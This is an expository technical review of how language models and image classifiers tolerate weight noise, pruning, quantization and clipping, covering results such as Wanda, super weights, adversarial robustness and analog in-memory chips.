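To check that the result did not depend on a few lucky draws, the researchers tested many random directions in the seven-billion-weight Qwen model. At a noise standard deviation of 0.01, they found with 99 percent confidence that the refusal score would stay the same in more than 90 percent of directions.

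The margin formula predicts the basin for a decision that is either right or wrong. The probabilities that the models assigned to text have no margin to cross, and they changed smoothly over the range in which the scores stayed flat. Margins do not fully explain the basin, however, because the wording of an answer often changed inside it while the final result stayed correct. Some of the choices between words had therefore flipped without affecting the score.

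This experiment adds noise but keeps every weight's trained value, so no signal is lost. Replacing the small weights would both add noise and subtract their trained values, and training determines the direction of that subtraction.

In a model with d weights, a small change in the most harmful direction moves a margin about √d times as far as a change of the same length in a typical random direction. For seven billion weights, it moves the margin about 84,000 times as far. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful directions, and all the abilities they measured collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

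They also moved the Qwen model along directions from further training. When the new data resembled the original data, the model behaved much as it did under random noise. Training on a general set of instructions gave a narrower basin, and ten steps of training on harmful requests made refusals collapse quickly while other abilities remained.

*NoisyCoconut* (2026) reports tests that instead add noise to language models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. As the noise grew, accuracy again stayed fairly stable at first and then fell steeply. When the noise had 20 percent of the hidden state's magnitude, accuracy was within 2 to 5 percent of its original value.

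That figure gives a rough scale for replacement noise, which also reaches later layers through their inputs. If a layer's weights were Gaussian and independent of its inputs, applying Shin's procedure to absolute values would add noise about 83 percent as long as the layer's output. If training had made the output five times as long as independence predicts, the noise would be about 17 percent as long as the output. The layer could then tolerate the noise because its weights match its inputs, but replacing the small weights would remove more signal if more of that match lay in them.

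## When small weights carry the answer together

Small weights can together account for a large share of the match between a layer's weights and its inputs, even when each one is negligible on its own.

If n features all equal 1 and their small weights all have absolute value s, the weights together shift the logit by ns when every sign is positive, but typically by only about s√n when the signs are independent coin tosses. With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, the shift is 100 when every sign is positive and typically about 1 when the signs are random.

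Much weaker alignment still has a large effect. Suppose 52.5 percent of these 10,000 weights have the sign that helps the correct class and 47.5 percent have the opposite sign, an imbalance too small to notice in a sample of a few weights. The surplus of 500 helpful weights adds 5 to the logit, five times the typical random sum.

The squared norm, which earlier sections used to measure concentration, understates the contribution of many small weights. Five weights of size 1 would add 5 to the logit, the same as the 10,000 small weights, but their squared norm would be 5 instead of 1. In a row with both groups, the five large weights would account for 83 percent of the squared norm but only half of the logit.

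### A small weight on a large feature

The contribution of a weight also depends on the feature it multiplies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built a pruning method called Wanda on this fact. They run a sample of text through the model and give the weight in row i and column j the score

|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of feature j's squared values over the sample. Removing this weight alone changes output i by W_ij times the feature, so the score is the norm of that change over the whole sample. Magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, gives the same ranking only if all features are equally large.

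Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in large language models with more than about six billion weights, a few features are around 100 times larger than the rest. A weight of 0.01 on a feature of 100 contributes 1 to the output, while a weight of 0.5 on a feature of 1 contributes 0.5. Removing every weight below 0.1 would discard the first weight, even though it contributes more.

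Large features make replacing weights with noise riskier than pruning them. The variance of the noise grows with the square of the feature, so replacing one weight on a feature of 100 adds as much variance as replacing 10,000 weights on features of 1.

Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights in the linear layers of the LLaMA language models, except the first and last layers, and did not retrain the models. They measured average accuracy on seven tasks and perplexity, for which lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the actual next piece of text.

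| Model | Measure | Original | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | perplexity | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-7B | accuracy | 59.99% | 46.94% | 54.21% |
| LLaMA-65B | perplexity | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-65B | accuracy | 66.97% | 62.74% | 66.67% |

The smallest half of a set of Gaussian weights holds only 7 percent of the squared norm, yet removing the smallest half of LLaMA-7B's weights tripled its perplexity. Much of this damage came from comparing weights that multiply different features. When Sun and colleagues ranked each weight's magnitude only among weights that multiply the same feature, perplexity rose to 8.86 instead of 17.29. Shin's method shares the weakness of comparing weights across features, because it applies one threshold to the whole matrix.

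Wanda scores each weight separately and so ignores alignment between weights. If we remove a set of weights from one row, the total squared change in the output over the sample is

Σ_j W_j² ‖X_j‖² + Σ_{j≠k} W_j W_k (X_j · X_k)

The first sum adds up the squared Wanda scores. The second has n(n − 1) terms for n removed weights, and it dominates when their contributions tend to have the same sign. SparseGPT, an older method, accounts for correlations between features and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. At 50 percent sparsity, where half of the weights are zero, it was barely better than Wanda on LLaMA-7B, with a perplexity of 7.22. At 70 percent, adding such an adjustment to Wanda lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65. Unequal feature sizes thus explain much of why magnitude pruning fails at moderate sparsity, but the combined effect of the removed weights matters more as more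 weights are removed.

### Small weights and difficult tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) proposed that small weights hold knowledge that language models need for difficult tasks. The name refers to parts of the genome that biologists once considered useless. Yin and colleagues pruned models by magnitude and varied task difficulty in six ways, such as giving the model fewer training examples, offering more answer options, or hiding the answer in a longer text.

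In one test, Yin and colleagues had the language model Vicuna-7B answer multiple-choice exam questions. When the prompt included five worked examples, they could remove the smallest 14 percent of the weights without losing accuracy. Without worked examples, the same pruning reduced accuracy. Across the six settings, the relative loss grew with difficulty, and pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT gave the same pattern.

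Part of this pattern may come from measuring the loss as a share of the original accuracy. Vicuna-13B scored 78.35 percent on the easiest of three tasks and 36.40 percent on the hardest, so a drop of four points would be a 5 percent loss on the first and 11 percent on the second. Guessing also sets a floor on accuracy, which is higher with two answer options than with four. A model probably has narrower margins on hard questions too, so any disturbance would change more of its answers. The link with difficulty is therefore weak evidence that small weights specialize in hard tasks.

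Their fine-tuning experiments are more direct evidence that small weights carry information. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a particular task. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa in four ways:

- They trained all the weights.
- They froze the small weights at their existing values and trained the rest.
- They set the small weights to zero and kept them there.
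- They set the small weights to zero but let them grow back during fine-tuning.

Both versions that started from the existing small values did better than both versions that started from zeros. Freezing the smallest 90 percent of the weights did not hurt performance on three easier tasks, and freezing up to 70 percent caused no visible loss on three harder ones. Frozen weights cannot adapt to the new task, so the advantage over zeros must come from the values they got in the original training.

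### Small singular values in transformers

Directions with small singular values, like small entries, contribute little to a matrix's norm, though the two are not the same. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow had earlier removed most of the singular values from image classifiers before accuracy dropped. In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), they found a different pattern in transformers.

In one experiment, researchers sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410m, a small language model, into ten equal groups by size. They then set one group to zero in all matrices of one type and measured perplexity. Removing the largest tenth greatly increased perplexity. In the two matrices of the feed-forward layers, however, removing the smallest tenth increased perplexity more than removing groups from the middle, whose singular values are larger.

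One partial explanation is the shape of these matrices. A random 4,096 × 1,024 matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ has singular values between about 32σ and 96σ, so none starts near zero. Training can then push some of them below this range, which weakens the corresponding directions relative to the others, so a small singular value can be a result of learning.

Staats and colleagues checked this by comparing the singular directions with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In one feed-forward matrix of BERT, an older language model, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for both the largest and the smallest singular values, compared with little more than 0.1 expected by chance. It was much lower for singular values in the middle of the range. A direction with a small singular value can still produce a substantial output if the inputs vary strongly along it, just as a small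 weight can when it multiplies a large feature.

The timing of the removal also mattered. When Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. During fine-tuning, the network had apparently stored part of what it learned in those directions, or other parts of it had come to depend on them.

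In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) report a related pattern for individual weights. Large gradients often fall on small weights during fine-tuning, more so than in training from scratch. Based on this, they designed a training method that updates only the small weights, and models trained this way generalized better in their experiments. Replacing the small weights after such training could erase much of what the model had learned from the new task.

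Even random weights can be necessary. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then removed the smaller singular values from those layers until the sum of the singular values had fallen by 80 percent. Accuracy dropped to chance, whereas a fully trained network's accuracy fell only from 53.5 to about 50 percent. As in the layer-resetting experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the later layers had adapted to the particular random weights in the earlier ones.

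### What better selection and retraining recover

One could still defend resilient classification by arguing that magnitude is a crude way to choose which weights to remove, and that a little retraining repairs the remaining damage. Both points have good support. Wanda avoided most of the damage that magnitude pruning did to LLaMA-7B. When Sun and colleagues then trained the remaining weights for up to three days on four processors, average accuracy rose from 54.21 to 58.15 percent and perplexity fell to 5.98, close to the original model's 59.99 percent and 5.68. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) also reports recovery close to the original accuracy.

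These results show that a network with half as many weights can perform nearly as well, but not that the small weights were noise. Wanda succeeds partly because it keeps small weights that multiply large features, while a size threshold would remove those weights. Retraining changes the surviving weights, whereas resilient classification requires the large weights to preserve the labels without any change to their values.

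Recovery also reveals little about how much the removed weights mattered, because retraining can rebuild a model that hardly works at all. In *Small LLMs* (2026), removing half of a model by cutting whole channels raised its perplexity on web text to about 24,700. After retraining on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it performed about as well as models that other methods had pruned by half.

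Yin and colleagues called the loss of small weights irreparable, which seems to conflict with these recoveries. The difference may lie in the training data. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned on data for a single task, while Sun and colleagues used general web text like the text language models first learn from. A model may need such text to relearn general knowledge, and a small set of task examples may not contain enough of that knowledge.

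### Which predictions are most exposed

Whether a label flips depends on its margin as well as on the change in the logits. If ρ is the density of margins near zero and D is the average size of a small change in the margin, the expected share of flips is about

ρD / 2

The formula includes a factor of one half because only changes toward the competing class can cause a flip. If 10 percent of decisions have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, an average change of 0.2 flips about 1 percent of all decisions. Felicio derived this formula for language models and compared nine kinds of compression and noise, including magnitude pruning and Gaussian noise in the weights. For the same model and text, those that moved the output probabilities equally far flipped nearly the same share of tokens, usually within 5.5 percent of one another. On this evidence, alignment makes pruning harmful because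 it moves the outputs farther, not because it selectively affects the closest decisions.

Rare classes are often among the first to lose accuracy when a network is pruned. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions. In the X-ray set, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. Average precision measures how well the network ranks images with a condition above those without it. Rarer conditions generally lost a fifth of their average precision at lower levels of pruning than more common ones. The rarest labels have few test images, in one case only 55, so their individual scores are uncertain.

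The same tendency appeared when Khalid and colleagues removed weights at random. Narrow margins for rare classes would explain this better than a special role for small weights. Uneven damage is not inevitable either. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) traces most of the unevenness in small detectors of network attacks to an avoidable flaw in the pruning procedure. In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026), pruning during training generally narrowed the accuracy gap between common and rare classes.

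Language models show a similar imbalance between languages. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. When the model had to write the answer itself, its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili. They had measured the feature sizes on English text, which may have given low scores to weights that matter mainly for other languages. Measuring them on a balanced mixture of languages improved the results.

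Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the original model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from four options. For 39 percent of these questions in Swahili and 12 percent in English, the pruned model could still choose the right option but could no longer write the answer. The first token of the right answer then typically ranked third or fourth among about 152,000 possible tokens. To write the answer, the model must rank that token first, whereas a multiple-choice answer only has to rank above three others. The seven tasks on which Sun and colleagues measured accuracy also supply the possible answers, so their averages may hide this kind of damage.

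The longer an answer is, the more likely it is that at least one token will change. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of changing, a 128-token answer has an 88 percent chance of staying identical, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance, and a 10,000-token answer almost never stays identical. After the first change, the model continues from different text, so later choices can change even where the original margins were wide.

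Very small disturbances can start this. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a language model kept all its weights but checked four tokens at a time instead of producing one, which altered the rounding errors in its arithmetic. Within 128 tokens, 90 of 150 answers had changed. When the model repeated the original procedure exactly, none of 60 answers changed. A different wording can still be correct, so these figures measure changed text rather than mistakes.

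Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, measured mistakes in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They pruned the models with SparseGPT, which does not simply remove the smallest weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a model with 14 billion weights.

| Weights removed | Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | Competition mathematics (AIME-25) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
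|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.4 | 54.2 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 82.4 | 35.8 | 62.4 |
| 60% | 67.6 | 26.7 | 37.6 |

At 50 percent sparsity, the model scored 18 points lower on the competition problems and 6 points lower on the easier mathematics set. Much of the decline came from answers that never ended. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the mathematics problems that a smaller model, with seven billion weights, had solved before pruning. As sparsity rose from 50 to 60 percent, the share of these problems on which the model failed to finish its answer rose from 3.8 to 16.8 percent, while the share with finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. At 60 percent sparsity, 41 percent of the unfinished answers already contained the correct result, usually in the first seventh of the text.

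Nguyen and colleagues tested the decision to stop in isolation by giving the pruned model the original model's reasoning up to the point where the original had stopped. At 60 percent sparsity, the pruned model gave the stopping token a probability of 92 percent on the same set of problems, so the decision had survived pruning. When the model wrote its own reasoning, however, it often got stuck in loops and did not reach such a point. At 70 percent sparsity, the probability was only 4 percent even with the original model's text, so pruning had damaged the decision itself.

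In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that removing whole neurons also lengthened a model's reasoning, whether or not it still solved the problem. So this effect is not specific to small weights, but it does mean that a test of single decisions on fixed inputs, like Shin's test on photographs, can miss failures that appear only when a model must build on its own earlier output.

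## When the large weights are the weak point

Replacement noise doesn't change the large weights, so a network can survive it and still be fragile. If a few large weights determine the label, changing those weights or the features they multiply may flip it.

Large weights become a weakness when an adversary chooses the change in the input, when a weight that multiplies a very large feature is lost, or when the amount of noise depends on the largest weight. Ordinary noise does no more harm on a large weight than on a small one with the same feature. In the margin formula, noise of variance t on a weight adds t times the square of that weight's feature to the variance of the margin, whether the weight is 0.01 or 10.

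### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network mislabel it. Random noise spreads over all directions, but an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that the network stretches most.

In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 inputs and a cushion μ of 0.1, random noise shrank to about a third of its relative size. For the most harmful change of the same length, the layer multiplies the relative size by 1/(μ√s), where s is the stable rank. If s is 4, that change grows fivefold, so the same layer can suppress random errors while amplifying deliberately chosen ones.

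Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied this problem in networks that are easy to compress. They call a list of numbers (q, k, ε)-compressible if the numbers outside the k largest have a q-norm of at most ε times that of the whole list. For q = 1, the norm is the sum of absolute values. A second quantity, the spread β, compares the k-th largest number with the largest:

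k-th largest = (1 − β) × largest

With q = 1 and k = 2, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both have ε = 1/7, but the first has a spread of 0.8 and the second has a spread of 0. Barsbey and colleagues apply the definition to a matrix's singular values and to its row sums. Each row sum is the sum of the absolute values of one neuron's weights.

For an h × h matrix whose singular values have exactly this ε and β, they prove that

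largest singular value ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × ‖W‖_F

The top k singular values make up a share 1 − ε of the sum of all singular values, and each is at least (1 − β) times the largest. The sum is at most √h times the Frobenius norm, which gives the bound.

At a fixed Frobenius norm, this limit rises as fewer singular values dominate or as their spread grows. A higher limit does not force the largest singular value itself to rise, however, and the limit can be very loose. For singular values of 10, 2, 1 and 1 it is 44, although no singular value can exceed the Frobenius norm of 10.3. A lower bound from the same work is better evidence for the claim:

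largest singular value ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) × ‖W‖_F

It gives 7.0 for the same four values. If k singular values account for almost all of the norm, the largest must be at least about 1/√k of the norm, so strong concentration creates a direction that an attacker can use.

### Dominant rows and dominant entries

The main results of Barsbey and colleagues concern whole neurons and singular directions, whereas Shin's argument concerns single entries. The difference matters because attackers can face different limits on how they change the input. One common limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the largest singular value then determines how far a layer's output can move. Another is on the change to each input number separately, and the largest row sum then determines how far any one output can move.

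Three 100 × 100 matrices with a Frobenius norm of 1 show how concentration affects each:

| Where the norm lies | Largest singular value | Largest row sum |
|---|---|---|
| spread evenly, random signs | about 0.2 | 1 |
| in a single entry | 1 | 1 |
| spread evenly over one row | 1 | 10 |

Putting a layer's whole weight norm into one entry makes the layer five times as sensitive to an input change whose overall length is limited, but no more sensitive to one that is limited separately for each input. Under the per-input limit, a dominant row is worse than a single dominant entry, because an attacker can push all hundred inputs in the harmful direction at once.

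An experiment by Barsbey and colleagues fits this calculation. They penalized the absolute value of every weight, which pushes many individual weights toward zero. The penalty could offset the harm from dominant rows when the attack was limited in how much it could change each pixel. It didn't help when a few singular values dominated and the limit applied to the length of the change.

### What happened to trained networks under attack

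Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They held the layer's Frobenius norm fixed to separate the effect of concentration from that of the overall size of the weights, and penalized the sum of the singular values so that a few of them would dominate. As the penalty grew, the network could lose more of its small singular values without losing accuracy, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions, as the theory predicts.

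Larger fully connected networks showed the same decline on CIFAR-10, as did the image classifier ResNet-18, which was trained with ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm. With dominant neurons, ResNet-18's robustness rose slightly before it fell.

They also fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on SVHN, with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent.

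| Penalty strength | ViT, normal images | ViT, attacked | Swin, normal images | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

Swin lost only 1.4 points on normal images but 30 points under attack. Shin's test measures accuracy on normal images, so it could not detect this kind of weakness.

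Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, made networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones still did worse than the others.

Concentration also made the networks vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one fixed change fools the network on many images. When Barsbey and colleagues raised the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights, the networks became more vulnerable to changes tailored to each image but not to universal ones. A dominant direction in the weights is the same for every image, which would explain the difference.

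The test of the full bound used networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, which had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The bound multiplies the limits for the separate layers and corrects for how well the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up. Across networks of different rank, its correlation with the measured gap between attacked and normal loss was 0.947, so it can rank these networks by robustness. It cannot predict their loss under attack, because it was about ten times too large.

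A setting that makes a network more compressible can also make it more robust at first. Barsbey's 2021 experiments linked larger training steps to heavier tails and better pruning. In the 2025 experiments, larger initial steps improved robustness to attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount, but the benefit disappeared once a few rows began to dominate.

Without pruning, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with no concentration penalty did better on both normal and attacked images than one trained to be compressible. After heavy pruning, the compressible network did considerably better on both. Concentration can therefore be worthwhile if the network has to be pruned anyway.

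### Single weights that a language model cannot lose

In some language models, removing one particular weight ruins the output. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. In Llama-7B, they compared setting the super weight to zero with removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
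|---|---|---|
| original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| without the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |

A weight is therefore not important just because it is large, and a model's predictions need not depend on the few most extreme values in a histogram of its weights. But the 7,000 weights are only about one in a million of the model's total, so the predictions may still depend heavily on the large weights as a group.

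The super weight lies in the down projection, the last matrix of a feed-forward layer, in an early layer of the network. It matters because it multiplies a very large feature. Their product dominates one of the layer's outputs, and skip connections carry this huge value through all the later layers. Removing the super weight reduced the value by 75 percent. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the value by hand, the model recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

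Removing the model's super weight shifts probability toward common words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. After the removal, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 percent.

A super weight's exact value matters much less than its presence. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3, and in each model some factor above 1 slightly improved average accuracy. Moderate noise on a super weight may therefore do little harm. A size threshold would also usually keep a super weight, because it is an outlier, though not the largest weight. The danger comes from faults or compression methods that erase the super weight.

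Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models with known super weights. Setting between one and six weights to zero raised perplexity enormously in all five, from 13 to about 48,000 in OLMo-1B. As in the pruning tests, the damage could be less visible in multiple-choice scores. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose to about 42,000, but its accuracy on one set of science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent.

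In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues instead removed the two largest down-projection weights, with no measurable effect. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had larger top weights than OLMo-1B. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but this test cannot establish that, because a search by size may have missed them. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for spikes in a layer's inputs and outputs.

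Changing large weights can also do harm when none of them is removed. Subramanian and colleagues trained the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65 to 25.30 percent, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections instead raised accuracy to 64.18 percent, although they ran this comparison only once. They attribute the drop to large, uncoordinated changes in the selected weights, some of which moved by as much as 31 percent while the weights around them stayed fixed.

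Some newer designs may depend less on single weights. A mixture-of-experts model contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for spikes in several such models and removed the weights that seemed to cause them. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. Its three super weights were in experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical. Wesel suspects that the way Qwen3-MoE balances work among its experts lets them specialize more, but has not tested this.

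Small groups of neurons can be a weak point too, not just individual weights. Qin (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that switching off 3 to 10 neurons, almost all of them in down projections, could destroy a model's language ability.

### Noise that grows with the largest weight

So far, the noise on small weights has had a fixed variance t. On some hardware the variance grows with the largest weight, so one outlier makes every other weight less accurate.

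Analog in-memory chips are an example. They store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device, apply the inputs as voltages, and add up the resulting currents. The devices have a limited range of conductances, so the largest weight determines the scale for the others. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) already measured weight noise as a fraction of a layer's largest weight. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, use a separate scale for each output. In the notation used here, their simple noise model is

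noisy W_ij = W_ij + γ × (largest absolute weight in row i) × G_ij

With γ = 0.02, each weight in a row whose largest weight is 0.1 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. If one weight in the row is 1.0 instead, the standard deviation rises to 0.02 for every weight in that row. With 1,000 features equal to 1, the standard deviation of the noise in the logit rises from 0.06 to 0.63. The chance that noise flips a margin of 1 against a competing class whose row has no outlier then rises from practically zero to about 6 percent per draw.

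Concentration therefore puts a row at a disadvantage here, although it helps the row survive replacement. In a row of 4,096 weights, the norm of the noise is γ√4,096 = 1.28 times the largest weight. If the weights are Gaussian, the largest is typically 3.7 standard deviations, and the noise is about 7 percent of the row's norm. If a single weight holds nearly all of the row's norm, the noise is larger than the row itself.

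Simple quantization has the same problem. A symmetric four-bit grid has seven steps on each side of zero, so each step is a seventh of the largest weight. If that weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1 and no weight moves by more than 0.05. An outlier of 7 raises the step to 1, so rounding sets every weight below 0.5 in absolute value to zero, as pruning with a high threshold would.

### Training with clipped weights

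One remedy is to keep the largest weights from growing. Büchel and colleagues took two existing language models and trained them further on 20 billion tokens of text that the models generated. After every training step, they clipped each weight to a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the weights feeding the same output. They also added Gaussian noise to the weights whenever the model processed text during training, so that it learned to work with noisy weights.

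They then tested the models with noise modelled on that of a real analog chip. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks. Unlike the originals, the retrained models also had to work with inputs and outputs rounded to eight bits.

| Model | Without weight noise | With chip noise |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 70.03% | 62.02% |
| Phi-3-mini, retrained | 68.44% | 66.22% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 45.49% | 35.68% |
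| Llama-3.2-1B, retrained | 43.22% | 40.91% |

Retraining lowered scores by about two points without noise and raised them by four to five points with it. The gain was larger on some harder tasks. With chip noise, the original Phi-3-mini's score on school mathematics problems fell from 79.9 to 58.5 percent, while the retrained model scored 71.4 percent. Noise also reduced the original model's average refusal rate for harmful requests from 82 to 73 percent, but hardly changed the retrained model's rate.

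Clipping contributed more to this robustness than the injected noise did, and the two together worked best. Without outliers, ordinary weights can use more of the conductance range, so the same device errors matter less. The real chip does not follow the simple formula exactly, because higher conductances have more noise, but they still have a better signal-to-noise ratio because even the lowest conductances have a minimum amount of noise.

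Another test supports this explanation. Büchel and colleagues divided the large matrices into smaller tiles, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affected fewer weights. This raised the original Phi-3-mini's accuracy under noise by 1.76 points but did not help the retrained model, whose weights were already in a narrow range. The narrow range also helped with rounding, and the retrained model still averaged 66.64 percent after simple rounding to four bits.

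Clipping a trained model without retraining it is riskier, because it changes the large weights that the model relies on. On analog chips, according to *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), a lower clipping limit reduces rounding errors but distorts more of the large values. Yu and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off in ordinary quantization by clipping all the outliers, rounding the weights, and then restoring the super weight to its original value. When large blocks of weights shared one rounding grid, their models lost less accuracy with this method than with plain rounding.
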